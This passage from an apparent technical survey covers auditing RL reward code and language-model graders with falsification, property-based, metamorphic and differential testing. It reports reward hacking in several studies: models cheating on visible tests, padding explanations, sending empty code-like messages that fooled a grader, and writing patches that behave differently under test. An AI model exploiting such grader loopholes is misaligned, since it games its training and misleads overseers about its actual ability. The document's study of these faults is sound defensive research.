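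*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) compared its tool, FlexiFal, with the 2024 entrants and found nearly the same success rates but very different numbers of simulations. FlexiFal also found violations of two requirements for which most of the other tools found none.

The competition's models include a gearbox, a levitating magnet, a line of cars and a steam condenser, but no robot that handles objects. In manipulation tasks, a run's outcome changes abruptly depending on whether a finger just touches or just misses the cube, so optimisers may do worse on these tasks than the competition's results suggest.

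### What a run proves, and what an empty search leaves open

Falsification avoids the solver's impossible witnesses because every score comes from an episode that the simulator has run. If the episode began in a permitted state and used permitted actions, the agent could do the same thing in training. The designers can confirm the result by replaying the actions with the same random seed, if they saved the actions exactly. In the competition, the checking program rejected some of one tool's inputs because the tool had rounded the throttle values up to 61.2 degrees, just outside the permitted range, when it wrote the file.

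A physical robot might not be able to tip the cube as in the simulated run, but an agent that trains in the simulator will still earn the reward there.

A fault may exist even when a search finds nothing. For example, one competition requirement concerns the distance between the last two of five cars in a line. Random search found no violations in ten trials of 1,500 simulations each, while ForeSee found violations in eight out of ten trials.

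A random search that finds no exploit still provides a weak statistical guarantee. If 3,000 independent random runs contain no exploit, the designers can be 95% confident that random actions produce one in fewer than about 0.1% of runs. (Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 1.8 million runs for the same conclusion.) This guarantee covers only how often random actions find an exploit, not how often a trained agent will use it.

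Another approach is to measure how evenly the runs cover the space of possible inputs or states. Full coverage of the states is usually impossible because many are unreachable, so the guidance for one measure is to stop when new runs add little coverage. Coverage limits how much the return can vary between tested runs only if similar runs have similar returns. This assumption fails at the bonus threshold, where the return jumps by 10.

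Part-X, another algorithm in Ψ-TaLiRo, fits statistical models to the robustness and estimates what share of the inputs violates the requirement. Its competition results show that these estimates can be too low. For one gearbox requirement, its upper bound on this share was zero at 95% confidence, although it had found violations in all ten trials. Random search needed an average of 74 simulations to find a violation of the same requirement, which suggests that more than 1% of inputs violate it. For the line of cars, Part-X found no violation and again gave an upper bound of zero. Khandait and colleagues report these bounds without analysing them.

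Proof is possible for simpler systems. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) proves or refutes STL requirements for linear systems with up to 1,000 state variables in under a minute, but a robot that pushes and grips objects is not linear.

### Training as a search for reward faults

One objection to such searches is that the learning algorithm will find the faults that matter during training, and designers can fix them as they appear. Experience with language models partly supports this. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a team that audited its training environments in advance, yet concluded that "the real test came during training". During the run, the team merged 305 fixes across 114 repositories of environment code. Some of these fixed broken tasks rather than exploits, but the earlier audits had clearly missed a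 great deal.

One reply is that an audit can take less computation than training. An audit needs to find only one bad episode, while training has to produce an agent that copes with every starting position. A search with 1,500 simulations of 100 steps each uses 150,000 steps, whereas training a robot to handle objects often takes millions. If the designers discover the fault only after training, they also have to train again. But training will happen anyway, so an audit that finds nothing only adds to the total computation.

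An audit can also start an episode from any state. Random actions may almost never turn an upright cube over, but if the episode starts with the cube on its side, one more quarter turn earns the bonus. Researchers also choose starting states when they test trained agents. Tappler, Córdoba and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a way to complete levels of Super Mario Bros. and then placed the agent near the points where the search had to backtrack, since those points are dangerous. Eniser, Gros and colleagues, in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, took random actions and kept the resulting states that differed enough from those already collected. An exploit found from a state where a designer placed the objects by hand may never occur in training.

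The independent requirement is probably the audit's greatest advantage. In training, a rising return looks the same whether the robot has learned to lift the cube or to tip it over, and someone has to watch the episodes to find out. But designers can use the requirement in training too, by logging ρ next to the return. Episodes with a high return and a negative ρ will then stand out as soon as the agent produces them.

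The logging is worth adding even after a clean audit, because a trained agent can react to what happens, which a search over fixed action sequences cannot do. The agent can therefore correct a slipping grip and carry out a trick that takes hundreds of precise movements. The audit can also use reinforcement learning for its own search. CRLFal, a tool in the 2026 competition, trains an agent to break requirements and succeeded in eight of ten trials on the line of cars. Corso and colleagues consider such methods well suited to long episodes and random environments, but warn that they may need many simulations and a delicate training procedure, which would cancel much of the effort the audit saves.

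### Applications to reward functions

No published study appears to have used STL falsification to audit the hand-written reward code of a simulated task, so the evidence that it would work there is indirect and comes mostly from control systems.

Several projects use the same techniques for other purposes. Tappler's and Eniser's teams used them to test agents rather than rewards. *Falsification-Based Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses a falsifier during training as the agent's adversary. *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2016) uses the robustness of a requirement as the reward for tasks such as placing toast, and reports faster learning than with hand-designed rewards. This removes the risk that the requirement and the reward disagree, but the requirement can then no longer serve as an independent check on the reward.

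Work on learned rewards, which a neural network computes, comes closer. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) takes part of an agent's run, generates an alternative that the agent could have followed, and shows a person the average reward of each. The person can then judge whether the reward encourages the right behaviour, but the method doesn't search for the worst case.

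Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, search for exploits and use a second judge to check the scores. They trained one language model, the "hacker", to earn high scores from a fixed reward network. A second network, the "auditor", learned to recognise undeserved scores from the reward network's internal activity. The hacker earned extra reward for fooling the auditor and was penalised for drifting too far from ordinary text, much as a falsifier is restricted to permitted inputs. The auditor serves the same purpose as the requirement on the cube's gap, but it is also a trained network and can be wrong.

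The team then trained new models and reduced the reward whenever the auditor flagged a possible exploit. In one test, a model could either solve a programming problem or cheat by exploiting tests it could see. According to GPT-4's classification, Llama-3.1-8B cheated in 56.9% of cases after ordinary training and in 18.4% after training with the auditor. When the team used the hacker's responses to retrain the reward network, without an auditor, the rate was 32.3%.

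## Testing reward code with random inputs and general properties

A falsifier must run the simulator for every attempt, but the reward function alone usually takes microseconds, so designers can call it thousands of times after every edit. Property-based testing, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes introduced in 2000 with the tool QuickCheck, automates those calls. The designers write a generator, which produces random inputs, and a property, a condition that must hold for every input. Similar tools include Hypothesis for Python and ScalaCheck for Scala.

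For the cube reward, the generator could draw d, v, e and h from their ranges, and the property could be that the reward stays at or below 105. Suppose the tool finds a failure at d = 0.0002, v = 2.2, e = 31.7 and h = 0.64, where the reward is 108.1. It then shrinks the input by trying simpler values and keeping those that still make the property fail. It can replace d, v and e with 0, but h has to stay above 0.05, so it might stop at h = 1. The reward there is 110, and a reader can see from the zeros that speed and effort don't cause the failure.

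The shrunken input violates the invariant d ≥ h, so it is a false alarm. A generator that draws the cube's position and computes d and h from it would avoid this false alarm.

### Metamorphic relations

For most inputs, nobody knows the correct reward. If the designers could calculate it independently, they would already have a second reward function. They often do know how two rewards should compare, and a metamorphic relation states such a comparison. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *MDPMORPH*, define it as an implication about a program f:

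Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ))

If the inputs satisfy Rᵢ, the outputs must satisfy Rₒ. For example, Rᵢ could require that x₂ be the same as x₁ except that the cube is 10 cm closer to the goal, and Rₒ could require that the second reward be higher.

The table lists properties that apply to many reward functions. The first two concern a single input, and the others compare two or more. In the formulas, s is the whole scene and r is the reward. The faults are invented, except the last, which occurred in a published experiment.

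| Property | Formula | A fault that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| finite output | r(s) is neither infinite nor NaN | dividing by the effort when the motors are off |
| declared range | low ≤ r(s) ≤ high | adding the bonus twice |
| monotonicity in progress | if d₁ < d₂, then r(d₁, …) > r(d₂, …) | a wrong sign, so that distance earns reward |
| mirror symmetry | r(mirror image of s) = r(s) | penalising the sideways offset instead of its absolute value |
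| translation | r(s shifted by c) = r(s) | a goal position typed into the code |
| change of units | r(s in centimetres) = r(s in metres) | a threshold of 0.05 left as it was after a switch to centimetres |
| no forbidden variables | r(s, z) = r(s, z′) | measuring the distance from the camera instead of the cube |
| no gain from a cycle | shaping reward around a cycle = shaping reward for waiting | paying for progress without charging for retreat |

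A symmetry test is valid only if the task has that symmetry. For translation, the test must move the robot, the cube, the table and the goal together. It should allow a small difference between the two rewards, because translation changes the rounding. It should also skip heights extremely close to 5 cm, where rounding alone can add or remove the bonus.

A monotonicity test catches more bugs if it uses a strict inequality. The clamped reward clip(r, 0, 10) is 10 for an upside-down cube anywhere on the table, so it satisfies "moving closer never lowers the reward" but fails "moving closer raises the reward".

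The cube reward fails the units test, even if the designers convert both constants to centimetres. A motionless cube at the goal earns 1/(0 + 0.01) = 100 in metres but 1/(0 + 1) = 1 in centimetres. The speed term can reach 300 instead of 3, so waving the hand would earn far more reward than delivering the cube. Writing the closeness term as 100k/(d + k), where k is one centimetre in whatever unit the code uses, gives the original metre values in any unit. The speed term needs a similar change. The failure is harmless if the team always uses metres, but the test takes little effort, and someone may later copy the function into a simulator that uses a different unit.

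### Why a cycle should earn nothing extra

Designers often add small shaping rewards to guide the agent before it has ever reached the goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example in which every move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and the designers add 3 for each move to the right. Moving right and then back gives a total of 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so an agent that repeats this long enough collects more than the reward for reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

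Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace some well-known bugs of this kind to shaping rewards that don't come from a potential. A potential Φ gives each state a number, and the shaping reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is at most 1 and a reward t steps later counts γᵗ times as much. Wiewiora (2003) compares the potential to a topography, so that the shaping reward is the discounted change in height.

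Over T steps the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) cancels with −γΦ(s₁), γ²Φ(s₂) cancels with −γ²Φ(s₂), and so on. Only the two ends remain, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) also states:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

A cycle of L steps ends in the state where it started, so the sum is (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). This is 0 if γ is 1. With discounting, the sum is generally nonzero, and it is positive if the potential is negative, as when Φ is minus the distance to the goal. A test that requires exactly zero would therefore reject correct code.

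What must be zero is the gain over standing still. Waiting in s₀ for L steps is also a cycle of L steps, so it earns the same (γᴸ − 1)Φ(s₀). Suppose γ is 0.99 and the robot moves a cube from 50 cm to 40 cm from the goal and back:

| Shaping reward | Round trip | Waiting for two steps |
|---|---|---|
| potential-based, with Φ = −d | 0.104 − 0.99 × 0.095 = 0.00995 | 0.00995 |
| payment for progress only | 0.1 | 0 |

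The comparison also works when nobody has written Φ down, because the test only needs to call F. When γ is below 1, two-step round trips are enough. If every pair of states passes, one can set Φ(s) = −F(s, s)/(1 − γ) and solve the equations for the two directions to recover the potential-based formula.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that under potential-based shaping, single steps in a cycle can earn shaping reward, contrary to the common claim that a cycle generates none, but no agent can raise its return by looping. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the shaping reward for a six-step loop between neighbouring cells in a navigation task with γ = 0.99. Rewarding only progress gives up to 0.118 per lap, or about 2.0 in total for an agent that loops forever. Potential-based shaping gives at most about 0.06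 per lap, and an agent that did something else would collect the same total in the long run.

Episodes that end need one more test, which checks that Φ is 0 in every terminal state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that otherwise γᵀΦ(s_T) stays in the return and can change which behaviour is best. If Φ is −d and an episode ends when the robot drops the cube 1.5 m from the goal, the last shaping reward is +1.5. This is correct, but a designer might mistake it for a bug and change it.

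### A test for the upside-down cube

Turning over a cube that rests on the table should never raise the reward. In Hypothesis, the test could look like this:

```
@given(x=floats(0, 1.9),
       face=sampled_from(["bottom", "side", "top"]))
def test_turning_a_resting_cube(x, face):
    upright = place_at_rest(x, "bottom")
    turned = place_at_rest(x, face)
    assert reward(*turned) <= reward(*upright)
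```

The helper `place_at_rest` puts the cube x metres from the goal on the chosen face, with the hand still and the motors off, and returns the d, v, e and h that the simulator's code computes. The cube is upside down in about a third of the random cases, and the test fails in all of these except those where the cube is within about 3.5 cm of the goal. Shrinking would probably end at x = 1 and face = "top", where the upright cube earns 0.99 and the upside-down cube earns 10.99.

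If the generator drew only x and always set the cube down upright, both sides of the comparison would be equal and the test would pass for any number of samples. Drawing d, v, e and h directly wouldn't help either, because a properly lifted cube can give the same four numbers as an upside-down one. The helper must also take h from the simulator, because setting `h = 0` for every resting cube would prevent the test from detecting the fault.

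### How many samples it takes

If a random input triggers a fault with probability p, then n independent inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding the fault with 95% probability requires at least ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) inputs, which is close to 3/p for small p.

| Fault | p | Samples for 95% | Samples for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| cube upside down, pose generator | about 1/3 | 8 | 12 |
| cube reward above 105, uniform inputs | about 1/4,000 | 12,000 | 18,400 |
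| a one-in-a-million input | 1/1,000,000 | 3.0 million | 4.6 million |
| effort exactly 0, uniform 53-bit random numbers | 2⁻⁵³ | 2.7 × 10¹⁶ | 4.1 × 10¹⁶ |

Hypothesis runs 100 examples by default. If the inputs were uniformly random, a run of 100 would find a reward above 105 only about 2.5% of the time. Finding the case in the last row would take more than 800 years at a million samples per second. Hypothesis therefore tries special values, such as 0 and the ends of each range, more often than uniform sampling would.

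Coverage guidance also makes rarely run code easier to reach. The tool records which branches each input runs, keeps inputs that reach a new branch, and makes small changes to them. Suppose a faulty line sits inside three nested "if" statements, and a random input has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of satisfying each condition. Purely random sampling needs about a billion inputs on average to reach the line. A guided tool can satisfy the conditions one at a time and may need only a few thousand inputs, provided that its changes don't break the conditions already satisfied.

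This does not help test the cube reward, because the code has a single "if" and random heights cover both branches almost immediately. The upside-down cube runs the same lines as a lifted one. Any guidance needs a signal that changes before the fault appears. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) describes a similar difficulty for tools that use rewards to find situations where a trained agent fails. In one environment, every passing test earned the same reward, so the rewards could not guide the search.

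### Mutation tests of complete learning problems

In *Formal Specification and Testing for Reinforcement Learning*, Varshosaz, Ghaffari and colleagues (2023) applied property-based testing to whole reinforcement learning programs. They define a learning problem by its states, starting states, actions, transition rule, reward function and final states, plus a function that groups the states into a finite number of "observable" states for the learning algorithm. They test problem definitions as well as algorithms because, in their experience, many people run and debug the common algorithms, but each new task brings a new definition with new mistakes.

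Six generic tests apply to every problem. They check, for example, that every state has an observable counterpart, that no starting state is final, and that a step from one valid state leads to another. Designers add tests for their own task. For a car that must brake before an obstacle, the team required that braking never moves the car backwards, a rule their first version of the physics had broken.

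The braking car also has two reward properties. At equal speed, a car further from the obstacle must earn at least as much as a closer one, and at equal distance, a slower car must earn at least as much as a faster one. Ghaffari's dissertation, which reprints the paper, defines the reward as −100 for a crash and otherwise as the braking action, a negative number that is lower for harder braking. This formula doesn't contain speed, so the second property compares two equal numbers and cannot fail unless someone later adds speed to the reward.

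The default generator for this car draws positions between 0 and the largest double-precision number, although the obstacle is at 10. If the draws are uniform, nearly every generated car has already crashed, so a test of the first reward property would compare −100 with −100. The test on moving backwards uses a separate generator with positions from 0 to 10.

Mutation testing measured how good the tests were. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, and the tests "kill" a changed version, or mutant, if at least one test fails.

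| Program | Tests | Mutants killed | Mutants that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| pumps for drinking water | 31 | 43 | 16 |
| car climbing a steep hill | 20 | 24 | 7 |
| braking car | 17 | 25 | 0 |
| grid with wind | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| walk along a cliff | 13 | 31 | 1 |
| maze | 15 | 26 | 2 |
| golf | 12 | 9 | 1 |
| choice between slot machines | 5 | 2 | 0 |

The tests killed at least 90% of the mutants for six of the eight programs, and 167 of 194 (86%) overall. They killed all the mutants for the slot machines, but there were only two. Some mutants survived because the generators produced too few extreme values. Writing the generators took modest effort, with 68 lines of code for all the programs, including a trivial one that the team did not mutate.

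The generic tests alone killed almost half of all mutants. This is the study's most useful result for a programmer with a new task, but it provides little evidence about rewards. According to Varshosaz and colleagues, the generic tests caught mutants by checking the functions that group states and recognise final ones. The paper does not report how many mutants changed reward code. The mutation tool also could not alter arithmetic in Scala, the language the programs were written in, so no mutant of a task swapped a plus for a minus. In the braking car's reward, the tool could have changed the test for a crash but not the size or sign of a penalty. The 90% figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many reward faults such tests find.

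The team wrote a script to make arithmetic mutants of two learning algorithms. The tests detected all six mutants that swapped plus and minus, and Scala's type checker rejected the five that swapped multiplication and division.

### Tests of agents and learning algorithms

Other work uses similar methods but does not test the reward code. MDPMORPH, from the paper whose definition of metamorphic relations is given above, tests trained agents with nine such relations between pairs of runs. Its 80 mutants are altered versions of the agents' neural networks, and the relations detected an average of 84% of them across three standard tasks. MDPMORPH learns the tolerances for its relations by treating the original agent as correct, so it can find faults in later versions of an agent but not in the first one.

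Li and colleagues also assume that the reward is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that two rewards never differ by more than a fixed multiple of the difference between their states and actions. They call this assumption relatively mild, but the cube reward violates it at the bonus threshold. A tester who adapts these relations to a reward with thresholds may get false alarms near them.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Fuzzy Logic Guided Reward Function Variation*, test the learning program. Their method picks random states and an ideal action for each, then builds a reward that increases as the agent's actions get closer to the ideal ones. If training on such rewards doesn't make the agent follow them more closely, the method labels the learning program "Buggy". In complex environments, this worked better than having people judge the programs. The method replaces the designers' own reward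 code with the rewards it generates, so it cannot reveal a fault in that code.

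## Checking the graders of language models against stricter references

Graders are reward code too, but their inputs are text or programs, not measurements. This invented grader for arithmetic questions accepts an answer if the correct number appears anywhere in it:

```
def grade(answer, correct):
    numbers = re.findall(r"\d+", answer)
    return 1 if str(correct) in numbers else 0
```

The second line collects every run of digits. If the question is 12 × 4, the grader returns 1 for "12 × 4 is 48, and 2 more makes 50", which ends on the wrong number, and for "-48", because the pattern drops the minus sign. It returns 0 for the correct answer "forty-eight".

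Range analysis shows that this reward is 0 or 1, which would be just as true of a perfect grader. Taint analysis shows that the score depends on the answer and the correct number, as it should. The fault lies in which strings earn the 1, and strings have no useful numerical range. Graders that run tests are harder still to analyse, because their input is a program, and by Rice's theorem no tool can decide for every program whether it solves the task. (They also execute code that the model wrote, so designers must first close any route from agent-writable data to the score.)

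### Differential testing

Differential testing runs two implementations on the same input and reports cases where their outputs differ. William McKeeman described it in 1998 as a way to test C compilers. If two compilers translate the same valid program and the compiled programs behave differently, at least one compiler probably has a bug. The tester doesn't need to know the correct output beforehand.

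Designers can apply this to graders in two ways. They can give the same answer to a lenient grader and a strict one, or, if the answer is a program, they can run it beside a trusted solution. With two graders, there are four possible cases:

| | Strict grader accepts | Strict grader rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Lenient grader accepts** | agreement | possible loophole |
| **Lenient grader rejects** | possible unfair rejection | agreement |

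Someone still has to inspect the disagreements, because the strict grader may be the one that is wrong. If both graders have the same fault, they will agree and the comparison will not detect it.

A false positive is a wrong answer that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. False alarms and missed faults are instead errors of a tool that checks the grader.

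### Graders with planted faults

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* compares pairs of graders, one with deliberate faults and one strict, on answers to arithmetic questions, tool calls and short Python functions. (A tool call is a structured request, usually in JSON, that a model makes to another program, for example to send an email.) The table lists some of the faults.

| Output | Class of fault | Faulty grader | Strict grader |
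|---|---|---|---|
| arithmetic | loose extraction | accepts a number found anywhere | reads only the marked final answer |
| arithmetic | loose tolerance | accepts nearby wrong values | allows only a tiny difference |
| tool call | missing value checks | checks that required fields exist | also checks the tool's name and the values |
| tool call | duplicate fields | keeps one of two values | rejects the call |
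| code | too few tests | runs only the visible tests | also runs hidden tests |
| code | printed output | accepts the expected text if the program prints it | checks what the function returns |

A generator alters answers in known ways, so the experimenter knows in advance which are wrong. Over ten runs with different random seeds, the faulty graders accepted 83.2% of the wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of the wrong tool calls and 55.7% of the wrong programs, while the strict graders accepted none of them.

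These rates depend on how many of the generated answers target a planted fault, so they do not estimate how often graders in use are wrong. The strict graders' zeros are also weak evidence. Their design excludes exactly the faults that the generator targets, and a strict grader is only a proxy for correctness. None of the generated tool calls or programs were correct, so a grader that rejected everything would also have scored zero on them.

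Repairing the graders one step at a time shows how much each change helps. For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut the number of accepted wrong answers from 100 out of 120 to 28. Checking for contradictory final answers removed none of those, and a tighter numerical comparison removed all 28. For tool calls, checking the argument values helped most, reducing the count from 374 to 187 out of 500. For code, ignoring printed output reduced the count from 55 to 26 out of 100, and hidden tests reduced it to zero.

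The experiment also included a simple learner that chose among a fixed set of answer templates and received only the grader's reward. With the faulty arithmetic grader, it ended with an average reward of 0.97, but the strict grader accepted only 17% of its answers.

### What a stricter grader costs

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* then replays some of the generated answers through existing open-source software. The table shows the results for two arithmetic graders, the library math-verify and a stricter grader built on SymPy, an algebra library. Coverage is the share of answers that the grader could parse.

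| Grader | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| math-verify | 10 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.900 |
| SymPy-based | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 0.760 |

All ten of math-verify's false positives give the correct value in a sentence but lack the marker that the strict reference requires. Whether such an answer deserves a reward depends on the task's rules, so one could also call these differences of format.

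The SymPy-based grader avoided the false positives by accepting fewer formats. It still accepted all 40 correct answers here, but a model that phrases correct answers differently could lose reward. A false-positive rate therefore means little without the grader's coverage, the share of answers it can parse. In the replay, jsonschema, a library that checks the structure of JSON data, accepted none of 80 wrong tool calls, but it had parsed none of them, so the result is no evidence that its checks work.

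### Running a patch beside the reference fix

Software tasks usually have a trusted solution because someone has already fixed the bug. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, the source of the 22.4% and 57.8% rates given at the start, compares patches with these reference fixes. A language model writes a short script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and labels the inputs that the bug report describes. The script runs twice on the reference fix, to exclude inputs whose results vary between runs, and then once on each patch that passed the tests.

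This comparison lowered the rate for Claude Sonnet 4, the weaker attacker, from 28.6% to 22.4%. The model had passed the tests on 14 of the 49 tasks, but on three of them only with the reference fix itself or a trivially reworded copy.

Unlike a model in training, the attackers had the first 30 lines of the reference fix in their prompt, labelled as the solution to avoid. Without those lines, the rate for the stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, fell from 57.8% to 32.0%, and almost a third of its passing patches matched the reference fix.

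A stricter count, limited to differences on inputs the bug report describes, gives 8.2% of tasks for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. The estimated share of tasks with weak tests therefore ranges from 8% to 58%, depending on the attacker and what counts as wrong. The clearest loopholes fall into a few classes, such as patches that handle only the tests' own inputs or behave differently when a test is running.

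The same comparison works on training data. Researchers fine-tuned the model SWE-agent-LM-32B on 5,016 recorded attempts, selected because their final patches passed the tasks' tests. The audit ran 873 of these patches alongside the reference fixes.

| Result | Patches | Share |
|---|---|---|
| differs from the reference on some input | 530 | 60.7% |
| differs on an input that the bug report describes | 169 | 19.4% |
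| judged a wrong fix | 60 | 6.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 made the final judgement and called 60 patches wrong. A second model agreed on 56 of them and called another 32 wrong, so the share judged wrong is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. No person labelled any of these cases. In 15 of the differences judged harmless, the patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference fix did, so a mismatch sometimes reveals a fault in the reference.

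### Extra tests that reject the correct patch

Having a language model write more tests to repair a weak set can add tests that deny the reward to correct patches. When the audit tried this on tasks where it had found loopholes, 65 of the 105 new tests that gave a clear result (61.9%) failed on the reference fix. Some of the failing tests imported a module from the wrong place, and one required the opposite of what the function's documentation says.

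Running each new test on the reference fix exposes this error, but the test must also reject the wrong patch. Another language model judged whether the tests did so. Of its positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and only 31 of those were right. In 14 cases the test rejected the reference fix, and in 16 it accepted both the reference fix and the wrong patch. In the first run, the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

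A test is therefore worth adding only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong fix fails it. With this rule, a later round produced valid tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in the SWE-agent-LM training data.

Errors in the comparison program can also distort the results. One of the audit's scripts applied the parts of a patch that fit the code, discarded the rest, and ran the tests anyway. The script now stops if any part fails to apply.

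Even extensive repairs can leave loopholes. Repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, another software benchmark, took 404 hours. Afterwards, Claude Sonnet 5.5 found wrong patches that passed the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks.

### Changing a correct answer in known ways

Designers can also use metamorphic testing, in which they alter a correct answer and check whether the grader's verdict is still right. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) used it for a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks on a simulated phone. The grader compares every action that changes the phone's state with a reference sequence. It requires an exact match for items such as an email's identifier and uses a language model to compare message texts. For example, the verdict should stay the same if two independent actions are swapped, but change if the agent replies to the wrong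 email.

Froger and colleagues warn that such checks "only catch anticipated behaviors", so they also labelled 450 agent runs by hand. The grader agreed with 98% of the labels. Of the runs it accepted, 99% had succeeded, compared with 53% for a language model that judged whole runs by itself.

An agent trained with an early version of the grader as its reward still found a loophole. It learned to send messages full of code-like text that contained no answer, and the language model inside the grader accepted them. Adding a check on the style of messages stopped this. The loophole was discovered only in training, like many of the faults that the Avalon-M1 team repaired during its run. The labelled runs apparently came from agents that had not trained against the grader, so the 99% figure may not hold in training.

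Testing a grader on deliberately altered answers can reveal faults that an attacker misses. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* applied 780 changes to the reference outputs of 40 scientific tasks, such as scaling numbers, shuffling rows or inserting NaN. The graders for 35 tasks rejected every clearly wrong output, but the other five accepted at least one. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations of the optimum were NaN. A language-model agent with up to an hour per task had attacked four of these five graders and found no loophole.

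### A grader with an exact reference

Strict graders and reference fixes can be wrong, which makes it hard to measure another grader's accuracy against them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks small enough to check exhaustively. In these tasks, a set of rules allows or blocks an action based on ten features, such as the tool involved and the user's role. The features have 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can compute exactly which features determine each decision.

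A language model must explain a decision by naming the features responsible. Apart from penalties for long answers and wrong decisions, the exact reward is

F₁ = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of the named features that matter and R is the share of a complete reason that the model named. One of the faulty graders checks only whether the named features are enough to settle the decision. If three features matter and the model names those three and five others, this grader gives full marks, but P is 3/8, R is 1 and the exact reward is only about 0.55.

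Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each grader's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half. A grader that cannot tell good explanations from bad ones has an error of about 0.5. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each grader for 150 steps. The model's exact score on unseen rules started at 0.731.

| Grader used in training | Selection error | Exact score afterwards |
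|---|---|---|
| exact | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| confuses a few related features | 0.030 | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| checks only whether the features are enough | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

(Two numbers are results from two random seeds.)

In the run that ended at 0.667, the faulty grader gave a score of 0.940. The model had learned to pad its explanations with irrelevant features. The grader that checked only the decision had a larger selection error but did less damage. Almost every explanation stated the right decision and received full marks, so 137 of the 150 steps gave the model nothing to learn from.

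The direction of a grader's errors also mattered. In these runs, graders that scored explanations too high did about 2.3 times as much damage as graders that scored them too low, after adjusting for selection error and for steps without a learning signal. In all ten runs on other models and hardware, padding again lowered the exact score relative to training with the exact reward, but only by 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 originally. None of the possible causes the team tested accounted for the difference. The audit before training therefore predicts the kind of failure better than its size. The evidence comes from models with at most about 4 billion parameters.

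### Does training on weak tests do harm?

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) tested whether tests that accept some wrong programs damage training. Zhang preregistered the main experiment, fixing the question and the criterion for an answer before seeing the results. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 short Python tasks from the MBPP collection. In one arm, the reward came from the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it came from about 105 automatically generated tests per task. The arms were otherwise identical, with five runs of 400 steps each.

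Generated tests then scored both arms on 292 new tasks. The arm with the stronger tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. With 95% confidence, its advantage was below 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set beforehand. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but caused no measurable loss of ability.

The experiment was limited to small models and short tasks. Its two arms gained only about 1.6 to 2.9 points over the untrained model, so a loss of 0.75 points would have been a substantial part of the gain. Longer runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no increase in the tendency to reward wrong programs, although for one of them the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

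The stronger set of tests was also an imperfect reference. Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests and failed the generated ones. Only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. Most of the others failed because of problems such as generated tests that rejected correct code or used inputs the task did not allow. Counting every disagreement as a wrong program would have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

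A check that took little compute before training predicted on which tasks the weak tests would reward such programs. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the generated ones. The ranking of tasks by this share had a correlation of 0.80 with their ranking by the same share among programs rewarded during training.

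The wrong programs may have had only a small effect because a program that wrongly passes the tests for one task is usually useless for the next. In the group that Zhang examined most closely, all 55 wrong programs were different. A correct program also earned the same reward as a wrong one that passed, so the reward did not favor wrong programs. Padding, by contrast, raised the reward on almost any question, as did the code-like messages in the phone tasks. Designers with limited time should therefore probably fix faults in how a grader reads every answer before gaps in the tests for single tasks. This difference may be smaller for larger models if they learn a general method for passing weak tests with wrong programs, and Zhang's experiment was too small to rule that out.

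## False alarms and how many of them developers tolerate

A warning about reward code is useful only if someone acts on it, and people stop acting on warnings that are usually wrong. False alarms can come from states the environment cannot reach, from correlations between variables that interval analysis does not track, or from a faulty reference solution. If real faults are rare, most warnings can be false even when the tool seldom flags correct code.

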